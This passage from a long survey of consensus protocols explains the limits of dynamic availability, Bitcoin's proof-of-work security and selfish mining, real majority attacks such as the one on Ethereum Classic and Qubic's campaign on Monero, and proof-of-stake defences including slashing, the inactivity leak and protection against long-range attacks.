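This argument does not depend on Sybil identities. Nieto, Neu and Ren give a version in *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (2025) in which everyone knows everyone else's public key. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer showed that the argument also works if nobody ever sleeps but the number of participants is unknown. In that case, the Europeans may think they are the whole network.

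A protocol can fail to keep participants in agreement even if it knows their number to within a factor of two. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite a result of Pass and Shi for proof-of-work protocols, in which participants spend computing power to gain influence. If such a protocol has to operate with any number of participants between n and 2n, it can't stay consistent when the network splits. When 2n participants split in half, each half could be a complete network of the smallest permitted size, so it has to keep operating. By contrast, if at least 51 of 100 honest members were always awake, they could wait for 51 votes, and two separate groups could never both collect that many.

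Knowing a few other members beforehand can also help. *Knowledge Connectivity Requirements for Solving BFT Consensus with Unknown Participants* (2024) notes that the older work on consensus with unknown participants covers partially synchronous networks. If the Europeans know of some Americans and know that nobody sleeps, they can tell that part of the network is missing, and they can wait.

A similar ambiguity limits speed in a synchronous network. Engineers have to set the maximum delay cautiously, perhaps at ten seconds, even though most messages arrive in a tenth of a second. In the dynamically available setting, no protocol can guarantee optimistic responsiveness, which means confirming transactions at the actual speed of the network whenever everyone is honest (Theorem 7.4).

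To see why, suppose the Americans are asleep and messages within Europe are fast. A responsive protocol would let the Europeans confirm a payment within one second, for example. But the Europeans can't tell whether the Americans are asleep or are awake and sending messages that take the full ten seconds to arrive. If they are awake, they might confirm a conflicting payment in the meantime. To rule this out, the Europeans have to wait ten seconds every time. This result, too, depends on inactivity and not on Sybil identities.

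### A list whose members are all awake

In the quasi-permissionless setting, an honest participant on the list is always active, so silence must come from a fault or a delay. This restores the one-third bound on a partially synchronous network (Theorem 9.1).

The argument about overlapping quorums now applies to stake instead of members. If attackers hold less than a third of the stake and a decision needs more than two thirds, any two decisions share an honest supporter. The attackers also can't stop the system by staying silent, because all the honest participants are active. An attacker who splits ten units of stake among a thousand keys still has only ten units' worth of votes.

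Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden turned this idea into a complete proof by adapting HotStuff, a protocol for closed groups. Their protocol is deterministic and optimistically responsive. If attackers hold too much stake and make honest participants confirm conflicting transactions, the signed messages identify culprits who together hold at least a third of the stake. Neu, Tas and Tse had shown that no protocol can guarantee that culprits will be identified in the dynamically available setting when attackers may hold half or more (Theorem 7.3).

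The main complication is that the participants' decisions change the list of who can vote. A payment can move stake to someone new, and participants who have received different messages may disagree about who is on the list. The proof handles this by dividing the run into epochs.

The theorem also assumes that attackers never hold a third of the confirmed stake, but network delays can make this false. Suppose four people sit in a circle with one coin each, and only Dave is dishonest. In each of four rounds, everyone pays one coin to the next person, so they should all end up with one coin. But if the network is slow, the participants might confirm only one of Alice's payments to Bob, two of Bob's to Carol, three of Carol's to Dave and none of Dave's to Alice. Dave would then have all four coins.

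When payments can change who votes, a limit on submitted payments that seems sensible is not enough to guarantee safety and progress on a partially synchronous network (Theorem 11.1). A fixed list of members avoids this problem. With a changing list, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden solve it by assuming that honest people submit a payment only after the payments it depends on have gone through.

### Availability or finality

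Designers who can't count on every member being online have to choose between a protocol that may stop and one that may reverse its decisions. If 40 of 100 members fall silent, a protocol that needs 67 votes stops, which is safe but inconvenient if the 40 are just offline. A protocol like Bitcoin's continues with the remaining 60. But if the 40 are still running but cut off from the other 60, they continue too, and one group will later have to reverse some of its decisions.

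Neu, Tas and Tse (2020), in *Ebb-and-Flow Protocols*, call this the availability-finality dilemma. They propose keeping two ledgers, an available one that keeps growing when many members are offline and a finalised one that stays consistent when the network splits. The finalised ledger is always the beginning of the available one. A coffee shop might accept a payment as soon as it appears on the available ledger, while someone selling a house could wait until the payment is final.

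Members run two existing protocols side by side to produce these ledgers. One works like Bitcoin's and keeps adding transactions. Members regularly submit snapshots of its ledger to the second protocol, which is similar to Castro and Liskov's, and use it to vote on them. An attacker could submit a false snapshot, so honest members refuse to finalise any that contains transactions they haven't seen confirmed. The agreed snapshots, with duplicate transactions removed, form the finalised ledger. Adding the most recent transactions to the end gives the available ledger.

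The available ledger is safe and keeps growing if the network is synchronous and attackers make up less than half of the members awake. The finalised ledger is safe at all times if attackers make up less than a third of all members, though it may stop growing until the network recovers and everyone wakes up. Neither fault bound can be higher. The theorem about silence still applies, because during a split the available ledger may contain transactions that its users later have to reverse.

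Neu and colleagues developed this design partly because they had found a flaw in Gasper, the protocol then proposed for the next version of Ethereum. Gasper also aimed to combine an available ledger with a finalised one. A few dishonest voters can exploit the flaw by holding back their votes and releasing them to selected honest voters at the right moments, which keeps the honest voters evenly split between two versions of the ledger. Neither version gets the two thirds of the votes it needs, so nothing becomes final, and users can't rely on the available ledger either.

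With enough voters, any fixed share of attackers could do this, even in a synchronous network. They would need to wait for a favourable opportunity, which an attacker with 1 percent of the votes could expect after about 100 epochs. Combining two protocols with good fault bounds therefore doesn't guarantee a good bound.

### Two versions of the past

A member who returns after a long sleep also has to find out what happened in the meantime. An attacker can exploit this through backward simulation, which means taking control of members who were asleep and making it look as if they had been awake and voted differently.

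If the membership is fixed, returning members can ignore old messages and follow what the members awake now are saying, since most of them are honest. But if the membership also changes, returning members don't know whose messages to follow. They have to work out the current membership from past decisions, which the attacker may have faked.

Suppose Monday's list has 100 members, of whom 30 are awake and honest and 70 are asleep. By Friday, 100 new members, all awake and honest, have replaced them. An attacker then gets the keys of 40 of Monday's sleepers and uses them to sign a different decision for Monday, with a different list of successors. A newcomer who knows only Monday's list sees 30 votes for the real decision and 40 for the false one, and so joins the wrong network, even though awake honest members outnumbered attackers on the current list at every moment.

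Forward-secure signatures help only partly. Members regularly replace their signing keys and delete the old ones, so an attacker who takes over a member can't sign messages for earlier dates. This protects the votes of the 30 members who were awake, even if the attacker corrupts them later. The 70 sleepers were not running the protocol, so they didn't update their keys, and an attacker who corrupts them later can still sign messages for the time they were asleep.

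Nieto and colleagues found the exact condition under which agreement is possible when members both sleep and change. They call it simulation-resistant honest majority. For every earlier time s and later time t, it requires

|M(s) ∩ S(s, t)| < |M(s) ∩ H(s, t)|

Here M(s) is the list of members at time s, and H(s, t) contains everyone who has been awake and honest at some point from s to t. S(s, t) contains everyone the attacker controls at time t who has not been awake and honest since s. In the example, the left side is 40 and the right side is 30, so the condition fails.

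When the condition holds, a returning member can catch up using votes from the end of each epoch, when the members who are awake sign a vote for the current ledger, which includes the next membership list. The returning member starts from the last list it knows, follows the ledger with the most votes from members on that list, reads off the next list, and repeats until it reaches the present. The condition ensures that the true ledger gets the most votes at every step.

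Nieto and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary by supposing that the attacker can simulate at least as many of the old members as were honest and awake. They then consider a second situation in which the two groups swap roles. A newcomer receives the same two sets of messages in both situations, but the true history differs, so it must get the history wrong in one of them. The proof covers any condition that depends only on how many members are honest, asleep or corrupt at each time. It resembles the proof that Sybil identities make agreement impossible, but here the attacker uses the real identities of people who were asleep, so limiting each person to one key would not prevent the attack.

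A weaker condition is enough if members who leave sign a transfer of their membership and delete their keys. Even members who have been asleep must do this, but only once. In the example, the attacker could no longer use the keys of sleepers who had left honestly. Nieto and colleagues consider this realistic for stake-based systems, since people already have to sign a transaction to transfer their stake.

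Existing systems rely on stronger assumptions. Ouroboros Genesis, a later version of Ouroboros, requires sleeping members to keep updating their keys, which is demanding for people who aren't taking part. Ethereum and the Snow White protocol require newcomers to get a recent checkpoint from a trusted source. Supporters argue that newcomers already have to get the software from somewhere they trust. Nieto and colleagues reply that the software is fixed at the start, whereas somebody has to keep agreeing on new checkpoints, which is the kind of agreement the protocol was meant to produce.

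## How does proof of work replace counting participants?

Bitcoin can let anyone take part under any number of names because it gives influence to computing power rather than identities. Satoshi Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) proposed the system to stop double-spending, in which someone pays a shop with a coin and then signs the same coin back to himself. Both signatures are genuine, so the network has to agree on which payment came first. Nakamoto pointed out that if each IP address had one vote, anyone with enough addresses could outvote everyone else.

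### Blocks, puzzles and the heaviest chain

Miners are the participants who process payments. A miner gathers new transactions into a block and adds the hash of the previous block, so the blocks form a chain. It then tries one arbitrary number after another in the block until the block's hash falls below a set target. If the number and the transactions are valid, the other miners start working on the next block. The miner who found the number receives new coins and the transaction fees.

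Bitcoin's software adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so that blocks keep arriving every ten minutes on average. If computing power doubles, blocks arrive every five minutes until the next adjustment makes the puzzle twice as hard. The software calculates each adjustment from how quickly miners found the previous blocks, so it doesn't require a count of miners.

Sometimes two miners find a block at about the same time, and the chain splits. Each miner works on whichever block it received first, and everyone switches to the branch that gets ahead. Miners follow the chain that took the most work, although people usually call this the longest-chain rule. If miners counted blocks instead, an attacker could win with a long chain of easy blocks.

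To change an old payment, an attacker has to redo the work for the block containing it and every later block, then overtake the honest miners. A returning miner can therefore accept the chain with the most work without knowing who was active while it was away. Backward simulation doesn't help the attacker, because machines that were switched off did no work.

### Why extra identities win nothing

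Suppose each attempt at the puzzle succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, whether one identity makes them or a thousand identities share them. If a miner makes h attempts per second, it finds blocks at an average rate of hp. Splitting its machines among k identities gives

h₁p + h₂p + … + hₖp = hp

because the separate rates add up to the original one. A miner with 10 percent of the computing power can expect 10 percent of the blocks under one name, or 0.01 percent under each of a thousand names.

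An attacker could pass Douceur's puzzle tests one after another by reusing its machine, but in Bitcoin, solving puzzles in sequence on one machine is ordinary mining. Each solution applies to only one block in one position, because the puzzle includes the block's contents and the previous block's hash, so miners don't all have to be tested at once.

Proof of work doesn't solve Douceur's problem of counting entities, since someone with a warehouse full of machines has far more influence than someone with a laptop. Nakamoto called the system "one-CPU-one-vote", but that is only roughly true now that miners use specialised chips that do nothing except compute hashes.

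### How long a merchant should wait

Nakamoto analysed in detail an attack in which the attacker pays a merchant and secretly builds another chain in which the money goes back to the attacker. After the merchant delivers the goods, the attacker publishes the secret chain if it is longer.

Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p = 1 − q the honest share. If q is less than p, an attacker who is z blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (q/p)ᶻ. An attacker with 10 percent of the power has a (1/9)⁶ chance of making up six blocks, or about one in 531,000. An attacker with half or more of the power is certain to catch up eventually.

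The merchant can't see how far the attacker has got, however. If it waits for z further blocks after the one containing the payment, the attacker will have found λ = zq/p blocks on average in that time. Nakamoto treats the actual number as a Poisson variable, which gives the probability of a successful attack as

P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ) / k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed from k = 0 to z.

Against an attacker with 10 percent of the power, the risk is about 20 percent after one further block, 0.09 percent after five and 0.0001 percent after ten. At 30 percent, it is still 17.7 percent after five blocks and 4.2 percent after ten. Nakamoto also calculated how many blocks bring the risk below 0.1 percent:

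| Attacker's share | Further blocks | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 2.4 days |

Even with a fault bound of one half, a new payment is therefore not immediately safe. The closer the attacker's share of computing power is to one half, the longer recipients have to wait, and the risk never reaches zero.

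### Other attacks

Nakamoto's calculation assumes that the honest miners all work on the same chain, but an attacker might try to divide them. Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos (2024), in *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol*, analyse an attacker who can do this. They assume that the number of participants is fixed, though the participants don't know it, and that each can make the same number of attempts per round. A more powerful miner counts as several participants.

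Security proofs for proof-of-work blockchains establish three properties. The first is common prefix: if honest miners ignore the last k blocks of their chains, the chance that they disagree about the rest falls exponentially as k grows. The second is chain growth, meaning the chain keeps getting longer at some minimum rate. The third is chain quality, a limit on the share of blocks that come from attackers. These properties ensure that old transactions stay in place and that honest users' new transactions eventually get in, provided that attackers have less than half the computing power and messages travel much faster than miners find blocks.

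An attacker's share of the blocks can exceed its share of the computing power. If t of n participants are dishonest, they can contribute up to about t / (n − t) of the chain. An attacker with a third of the power could produce half the blocks, and one with 40 percent could produce two thirds.

Participants can vote by putting their choices in blocks, but counting one vote per block is safe only if the attacker has less than a third of the computing power. Garay and colleagues raise this limit to one half by having participants solve separate puzzles for their votes, designed so that the attacker can't shift effort between vote puzzles and block puzzles. Honest miners then need to add only some of the blocks, since any honest block can carry many participants' votes.

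Their proof does not show that miners have a reason to follow the rules. It also applies only to a fixed population, whereas Bitcoin's miners come and go.

### What network delay costs

While a new block is travelling across the network, some honest miners are still working on the old one. If they find a block, it competes with the new block instead of extending it, and one of the two goes to waste. An attacker working on a private chain doesn't have this problem. Dembo, Tse and colleagues (2020), in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins*, show that the attacker's share β must satisfy

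β < (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ)

Here λ is the rate at which all miners together find blocks, and Δ is the maximum delay, so λΔ is the average number of blocks found while a message is in transit. With ten minutes between blocks and a delay of ten seconds, λΔ is 1/60 and the limit is 49.8 percent. The limit falls to 38 percent at one block per delay and to 9 percent at ten. A currency that makes its puzzles easier to speed up payments therefore also lowers the limit.

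Dembo and colleagues also prove that no attack can succeed with a smaller share than Nakamoto's private attack requires. An attacker could start many branches from different points in the chain, but each would grow no faster than the single chain in a private attack, and the honest chain grows at least as fast as it would if every honest block were delayed as long as possible. If the private attack fails, some honest blocks get so far ahead that no earlier branch ever overtakes them, so everything before them is permanent.

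Blake, Feng and colleagues (2026) found an error in this proof and give a counterexample in *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol*. The proof had treated the difference in length between the attacker's and honest chains as a random walk, whose steps are independent. Their corrected proof reaches the same limit, as did an independent proof from 2020. The limit may be pessimistic because it assumes that every message takes the maximum time to arrive. *The Longest-Chain Protocol Under Random Delays* (2021) argues that the protocol may tolerate a stronger attacker when delays vary.

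### Agreement that doesn't depend on luck

Bitcoin's safety is probabilistic partly because an attacker can get lucky with the puzzles. *Fast Deterministically Safe Proof-of-Work Consensus* (Farahbakhsh, Losa and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a puzzle that takes a fixed number of hash computations. Participants attach solutions to their messages, and a voting protocol counts the work behind the messages.

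An attacker could still save up solutions for months and release them all at once to appear to have more computing power than it does. To prevent this, each message must include the messages its sender accepted in the previous round. Honest messages contain fresh random numbers, so any message that includes an honest message must have been created after it. A filter called Sieve uses these links to remove messages with false dates.

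Sieve works if attackers have less than half the computing power, but the complete protocol, Sieve-MMR, needs them to have less than a third. Its participants never reach conflicting decisions, as long as attackers can't break the cryptography or guess its outputs. Only the time to reach a decision is random, which is compatible with the theorem that deterministic protocols can run forever in this setting.

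The protocol isn't ready to replace Bitcoin's. It requires a synchronous network and requires everyone to send messages to everyone else in every round. Newcomers must also analyse the whole history with a method whose running time can grow exponentially.

### Selfish mining

All these limits assume that most miners follow the rules. In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed that a minority of miners may earn more by breaking the rules, using a strategy called selfish mining.

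1. When the selfish group finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts on the next one.
2. If the other miners then find a block while the group is only one ahead, the group publishes its own immediately. Some honest miners work on the group's block and others on the rival one.
3. If the group gets two blocks ahead and the others then find one, it publishes both. Its branch is longer, so everyone adopts it and the others' block is wasted.
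4. If the group is further ahead, it publishes one block for each block the others find, until its lead shrinks to one. It then publishes the rest.

Both sides waste work, but if the group is large enough, the honest miners waste proportionally more. With α as the group's share of the computing power and γ as the share of honest miners who work on its block in a tie, selfish mining pays when

α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

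If no honest miners build on the group's block in a tie, γ is 0 and the threshold is one third of the mining power. If honest mining power splits evenly between the two blocks, the threshold is one quarter. If all honest miners build on the group's block, selfish mining is profitable for a group of any size. With γ at 0, a group with 40 percent of the mining power would get about 48 percent of the blocks in the chain.

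The wasted work also slows the chain, so the group's extra share doesn't bring in more money until the software responds by making the puzzles easier. In Bitcoin, that can take up to two weeks.

Sybil identities can help with selfish mining even though they find no blocks. The group can fill the network with fake participants that spread its blocks quickly and ignore rivals' blocks. This brings γ close to 1 and the threshold close to zero. Eyal and Sirer propose that honest miners pass on both blocks in a tie and choose at random which one to mine on. Then γ is one half and the threshold is one quarter, regardless of how many fake participants the group adds.

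Selfish mining is dangerous because it could give one group a majority, though it doesn't directly reverse settled payments. Above the threshold, each member earns more as the group grows, so profit-seeking miners would want to join until the group had a majority. Eyal and Sirer expected this to happen quickly, but it requires miners to care more about their share of the rewards than about what an open takeover would do to the currency's price.

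### Who controls the computing power?

A miner with one machine might wait years to find a block, so most miners join a pool, whose members work together and share the rewards. A pool doesn't raise their average income, but it makes it steadier. The pool's operator usually decides which transactions to include and which block to build on. The machines may belong to thousands of separate owners, but the pool behaves like one entity as long as they follow the operator's instructions.

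Eyal and Sirer noted in 2013 that some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's computing power and at times more than a third. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.IO briefly reached about half, and members left after a public outcry. In 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together found close to half of all blocks.

The operators may not be able to carry out a long attack with these shares, because members can move their machines to another pool within minutes if they notice. But control may be more concentrated than the published figures suggest, because a pool can easily publish blocks under several names. Under proof of work, these Sybil identities win the pool no extra blocks, but outsiders may mistake one operator for several and can't check who holds the majority of the computing power.

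### Renting a majority

An attacker can rent machines instead of owning them if enough suitable ones are available. Smaller currencies are particularly exposed when their puzzles can be solved with common graphics cards or with the same hardware used for a larger currency.

Bitcoin Gold, an offshoot of Bitcoin designed for mining with graphics cards, suffered a majority attack in May 2018. The attackers deposited coins at exchanges, traded them for other currencies and then reversed the deposits, taking about $18 million.

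Ethereum Classic, which continues the original Ethereum chain after a split in 2016, suffered one such attack in January 2019 and three more in August 2020. The data company Bitquery estimated that the attacker behind the first August attack rented computing power for about $192,000 and double-spent $5.6 million.

Both currencies would have been safe if honest miners had controlled most of the computing power. That assumption is hard to defend when more power is available to rent than a currency's miners normally use, because an attacker could then rent a majority even if all the existing miners were honest.

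### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025 a blockchain project called Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy. Qubic paid miners to mine Monero, then sold the coins they mined to support its own token and pay them bonuses.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that Qubic mined 23.4 percent of Monero's blocks on average. Its share briefly passed 50 percent in some hours but never reached 51 percent over a full day or week. Monero hides who receives each block's reward, so the researchers identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the data, records kept by Monero users, and keys that Qubic later disclosed.

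The campaign still disrupted the network. By Lee and Kim's counts, about 3,000 of the 59,000 blocks observed didn't make it into the main chain, including some 1,800 found by other miners. Splits in the chain are normally one block long, but they became longer when Qubic was most active, so recent payments were less secure.

Selfish mining earned Qubic fewer blocks than honest mining would have. Its blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to 0 and the threshold was about one third. During the ten periods when Qubic seemed to be mining selfishly, it had 28.3 percent of the mining power on average. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts 24.6 percent of the main chain for that share, and Qubic got 25.8 percent. Even after Lee and Kim included the following periods, when the puzzles were easier, the shortfall was 4.0 percent.

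Poor execution also contributed. On at least eleven occasions, Qubic's miners wasted their own work by finding two competing blocks at the same position. Meanwhile, Monero users were intercepting Qubic's messages, reconstructing its secret blocks and trying to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and leaving transactions out of them.

Qubic may have wanted publicity more than mining rewards. Lee and Kim also consider a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker benefits from damage to the currency. Prices provide little evidence that this worked, since Monero fell by 1 percent and Qubic's own token by 43 percent between 1 August and 17 October. But a miner with goals like these might continue an attack that loses money, so a threshold based on mining profits can't rule out such an attack.

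### Combining resources

Requiring two kinds of work might make a majority harder to buy. *Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources* (Baig, Günther and Pietrzak, 2025) examines which combinations are safe against a private double-spending attack if honest participants have the greater combined weight.

Their main condition is that doubling computing power must exactly double a block's weight. Suppose the weight were the square of the power instead. Over ten hours, honest miners with three units of power would build a chain of weight 3² × 10 = 90. An attacker with two units would do 20 unit-hours of work, but could forge the timestamps to make it look like one hour at 20 units, for a weight of 20² × 1 = 400. If weight is proportional to power, forging the timestamps this way doesn't increase the chain's weight.

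Disk space alone doesn't work in the fully permissionless setting, because an attacker can use the same disk to simulate a year of history in much less time. The cryptocurrency Chia gets around this by multiplying disk space by the speed of a calculation whose steps have to happen one after another.

A system that uses two kinds of puzzle, with computing power W₁ and W₂, could in theory safely add the two, but miners would probably spend all their money on the cheaper kind. Baig and colleagues prefer √W₁ × √W₂ or the smaller of W₁ and W₂, since both reward investment in each kind. Under the square-root rule, an attacker with 90 percent of one kind would still need more than 10 percent of the other. That requirement is modest, and it helps only if the same supplier doesn't control both kinds. The analysis leaves out selfish mining and doesn't prove safety against every other attack.

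### What security costs

Nakamoto argued that somebody with a majority of the computing power would earn more by mining honestly than by undermining a currency they were invested in. The economist Eric Budish replied in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) that whether honest mining pays more depends on how much an attacker could steal.

If miners earn R per block, competition should lead them to spend about R on finding each one. An attacker who wants to outpace them for t blocks therefore has to spend at least about tR. If a successful attack is worth V, deterring it requires

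tR > V, or R > V/t

Suppose an attack takes 100 blocks and could earn the attacker $1 billion. It would be unprofitable only if miners earned more than $10 million per block. At one block every ten minutes, that comes to over $500 billion a year, even if nobody ever attacks. Doubling the amount at stake would double this total. The true requirement could be higher, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for its own blocks.

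One reply is that specialised chips make an attack much more expensive. Bitcoin's chips have almost no other use, so attackers who owned their machines would lose most of what they spent on them, as well as the running costs, if the attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish accepts this, but it means that Bitcoin's security depends on the threat of its collapse. That threat wouldn't deter a saboteur or anyone who had bet on the price falling. It also does little to protect currencies whose attackers can rent machines and return them afterwards, as in the Ethereum Classic attack.

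Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues suggest another deterrent in *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020). The victim of a double-spend can rent computing power too, and use it to extend the original chain until it overtakes the attacker's. An attacker who expects this has less reason to start. But the victim needs to notice in time, find enough power to rent and have enough at stake to justify renting it.

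Exchanges can also wait for more blocks before accepting large deposits, or identify their customers and take thieves to court. Waiting raises t, and therefore the cost of an attack, but it slows payments. Identifying customers could deter theft without higher mining rewards, but it relies on the kind of trusted institution that Nakamoto wanted to remove from payments.

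## How does proof of stake replace counting participants?

Proof of stake gives participants influence in proportion to the coins they lock up as a deposit. These deposits are recorded on the blockchain, so anyone can look up which keys have one, how large each is and the total. Quorums require a known total, which the deposits provide. Bitcoin miners' machines exist outside the blockchain, so nobody can see how many the miners own.

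### A list that anyone can buy into

To join, someone locks up coins and registers a public key. The key stays on the list of participants, with a weight equal to its deposit, until the owner withdraws. Honest participants ignore messages from keys without a deposit, so inventing such keys achieves nothing.

A decision then needs the support of more than two thirds of the stake instead of two thirds of the members. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that this works on a partially synchronous network if attackers hold less than a third of the stake and honest stakeholders stay active. In the earlier example, an attacker facing 100 honest members needed 50 keys to reach one third. If each honest member deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, the attacker has to deposit 1,600 ether to reach one third, however many keys it uses.

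Some people object that a proof-of-stake network isn't really open, because nobody can join unless an existing owner sells them coins. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden reply that being unable to buy enough ether on an exchange is about as far-fetched as being unable to buy enough mining chips.

Researchers used to adapt each fixed-membership protocol separately to changing lists of stakeholders. *From Permissioned to Proof-of-Stake Consensus* (Komatovic, Lewis-Pye and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method, which runs the original protocol for a limited period and then restarts it with an updated list. The handover is difficult because members who disagree about the period's last block may also disagree about who the next members are. To avoid this, members submit special transactions when it is time to stop, and the period ends at the first finalized block by which a quorum has done so. The new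 protocol tolerates the same proportion of faults as the original, measured by stake instead of by number of members.

### How Ethereum makes decisions final

Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake in September 2022. Anyone who deposits at least 32 ether can run a validator, an identity that proposes blocks and votes on them. If the chain splits, validators follow the branch whose voters have more stake in total.

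Validators also vote on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals. Once validators holding two thirds of the stake have voted for one checkpoint and then the next, the first becomes final, and Ethereum's software won't reverse it.

A validator that signs two conflicting votes loses some of its deposit and its place on the list. This penalty, called slashing, gets larger if many other validators commit the same offence at about the same time. An isolated mistake costs relatively little, but validators with a third of the stake lose their entire deposits if they commit the offence together.

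*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on Ethereum's website, describes how an attacker's power grows with its stake:

| Attacker's share | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| One third | Stop blocks from becoming final by not voting |
| 34% | Make two conflicting chains final, if it can also control when messages arrive |
| Over 50% | Block transactions and reverse recent blocks |
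| Two thirds | Make any chain final without help, and reverse final blocks |

The attack at 34 percent works like the one with 50 keys. The attacker splits the honest validators into two groups with 33 percent of the stake each and votes with both. Each chain then has 67 percent, enough to become final, but the double votes cost the attacker its whole deposit.

An attacker that stops voting breaks no rule that leads to slashing, so Ethereum has a separate penalty called the inactivity leak. Suppose validators with 40 of 100 units of stake stop voting. The other 60 units are less than two thirds of the total, so no new blocks become final. Ethereum then gradually reduces the deposits of the absent validators. When these have fallen to 30 units, the active 60 make up two thirds of the remaining 90, and blocks can become final again.

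The leak also penalises honest validators who have lost their connection. If a network failure split the validators in half for long enough, each half would drain the other's deposits on its own copy of the ledger, and both copies would eventually become final.

Attackers with less than a third of the stake have to rely on timing. One with 30 percent can secretly build a block, vote for it, and release the block and votes just as the next honest block appears. The honest block has no votes yet, so the other validators follow the attacker's. Ethereum now gives a block that arrives on time a temporary bonus worth 40 percent of a round's votes, which puts the honest block ahead. The bonus also makes it harder to keep voters evenly split, as in the attack on Gasper that Neu and colleagues found. When comparing branches, Ethereum now also ignores validators that sign conflicting votes.

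### Votes that cost nothing

A miner working on two branches of a chain has to divide its machines between them, but a validator can sign votes for both in a fraction of a second. Without penalties, voting for every branch would be the safest way to collect rewards, since one of the votes is sure to be for the winner.

Attacks would be very cheap if validators voted for both branches of a fork. If validators with 99 percent of the stake did so, an attacker with the remaining 1 percent could decide which branch wins by voting for only one.

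Slashing discourages validators from signing conflicting votes by taking money from their deposits. Two conflicting votes signed with the same key are proof of the offence to anyone who sees them. Slashing works only while there is still a deposit to take, so Ethereum makes validators wait before they can withdraw.

### Rewriting history with old keys

After a validator withdraws its stake, the protocol has nothing left to take from it as a penalty. In a long-range attack, an attacker collects the old keys of people who have sold their coins and uses them to sign a different history, starting from a time when those keys still had stake. Unlike redoing years of Bitcoin's proof of work, signing years of false votes takes very little time.

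Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that, with ordinary cryptography, no proof-of-stake protocol can rule out this attack (Theorem 10.1). "Ordinary" here means that operations such as signing give an immediate answer that doesn't depend on when they are run. The theorem holds even if messages always arrive on time, all stakeholders are awake and the attackers never own any stake.

The proof compares three situations. Suppose Alice starts with all the coins.

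1. Alice sells her coins to Bob. Everyone is honest, and the network confirms the sale.
2. Alice sells her coins to Carol instead. Again, everyone is honest, and the network confirms the sale.
3. Alice sells to Bob, and the network confirms it. Carol then gets hold of Alice's old key and immediately produces all the messages that she and Alice would have sent in situation 2.

The network now has two complete histories, each with valid signatures. It can't accept both, because Alice could sell her coins only once. If it accepts the sale to Carol, Bob loses coins he already received. If it accepts the sale to Bob, the same attack works when Carol is the real buyer and Bob forges a history. In at least one of these cases, the protocol fails with a probability of at least about one half, minus a small allowance for bad luck.

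Someone who was online throughout might remember which history arrived first, but a newcomer receives both at once. The attack doesn't require Sybil identities and, unlike the backward simulation that Nieto and colleagues studied, it doesn't require the keys of people who were asleep.

Newcomers to Ethereum can guard against long-range attacks by getting a recent checkpoint from a trusted source and rejecting any history that doesn't contain it. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, this makes such attacks impossible, but that is true only if a newcomer's source is honest and the checkpoint is recent enough that the validators of that time can't have withdrawn their deposits.

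Forward-secure signatures are another remedy, but they work only if stakeholders erase their old keys. Nobody can check whether they have, and a stakeholder who expects to sell the old keys has a reason to keep copies.

A protocol could also require each part of the history to include the result of a calculation that more machines can't speed up. This assumes attackers don't have much faster hardware than everyone else. With hardware twice as fast, they could forge ten years of history in five.

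### Punishing only the attackers

An attack on Bitcoin might ruin the attacker by making the currency collapse, but this would hurt honest owners too. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) examines when a protocol can make an attack expensive for the attacker alone. It considers attacks that make honest participants confirm conflicting transactions, not those that only halt the system.

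Proof of stake can be as cheap to attack as proof of work if attackers keep their deposits. According to The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026), validators had deposited 43.8 million ether by the end of September 2026, nearly 36 percent of the supply, and were earning an average of 2.63 percent a year. If owners could earn about the same elsewhere, tying up a third of the stake would cost around 1,050 ether a day. Slashing would cost the attacker the entire third, or 14.6 million ether.

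Budish and colleagues prove that targeted punishment is impossible if honest participants may go offline and attackers hold half the resources, even when messages always arrive on time. The attackers can privately build a separate history and publish it later. Newcomers can't tell which half of the participants was honest, so a rule that punishes the attackers would punish the honest half if the roles were reversed. The result applies to Bitcoin and to longest-chain proof-of-stake protocols such as Ouroboros.

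Targeted punishment is also impossible if messages can take arbitrarily long and attackers hold a third of the resources. Suppose two honest groups, each with a third of the stake, temporarily can't reach each other. The attackers vote with both groups, which then confirm conflicting transactions. The attackers may sell their stake and leave before the groups discover the conflict and can slash them.

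If honest stakeholders stay active and messages arrive within a known time, a proof-of-stake protocol can punish attackers who hold less than two thirds of the stake. Budish and colleagues present one that uses two time limits. The first covers ordinary delays of perhaps a few seconds. The second, perhaps days or weeks, is the longest that honest people would need to contact one another in an emergency by any available means.

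After an attack, the conflicting signatures identify culprits. The honest participants have to receive this evidence before the culprits can withdraw their stake, then agree on a new starting point that excludes it. Two rounds of voting per decision aren't enough to guarantee that the evidence spreads in time, so the protocol uses three.

The two-thirds limit applies to protocols that must keep working against any attacker with less than a third of the stake. Designers can raise the limit if they accept a protocol that is easier to stop. For example, a protocol that has to keep working only when attackers hold at most 20 percent of the stake can punish attackers who hold any share below 80 percent.

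These results support several of Ethereum's design choices. The withdrawal delay gives people time to find and share evidence, and the inactivity leak gives stakeholders a reason to stay online. But the positive result applies to the protocol that Budish and colleagues designed, which has a third round of voting that Ethereum lacks.

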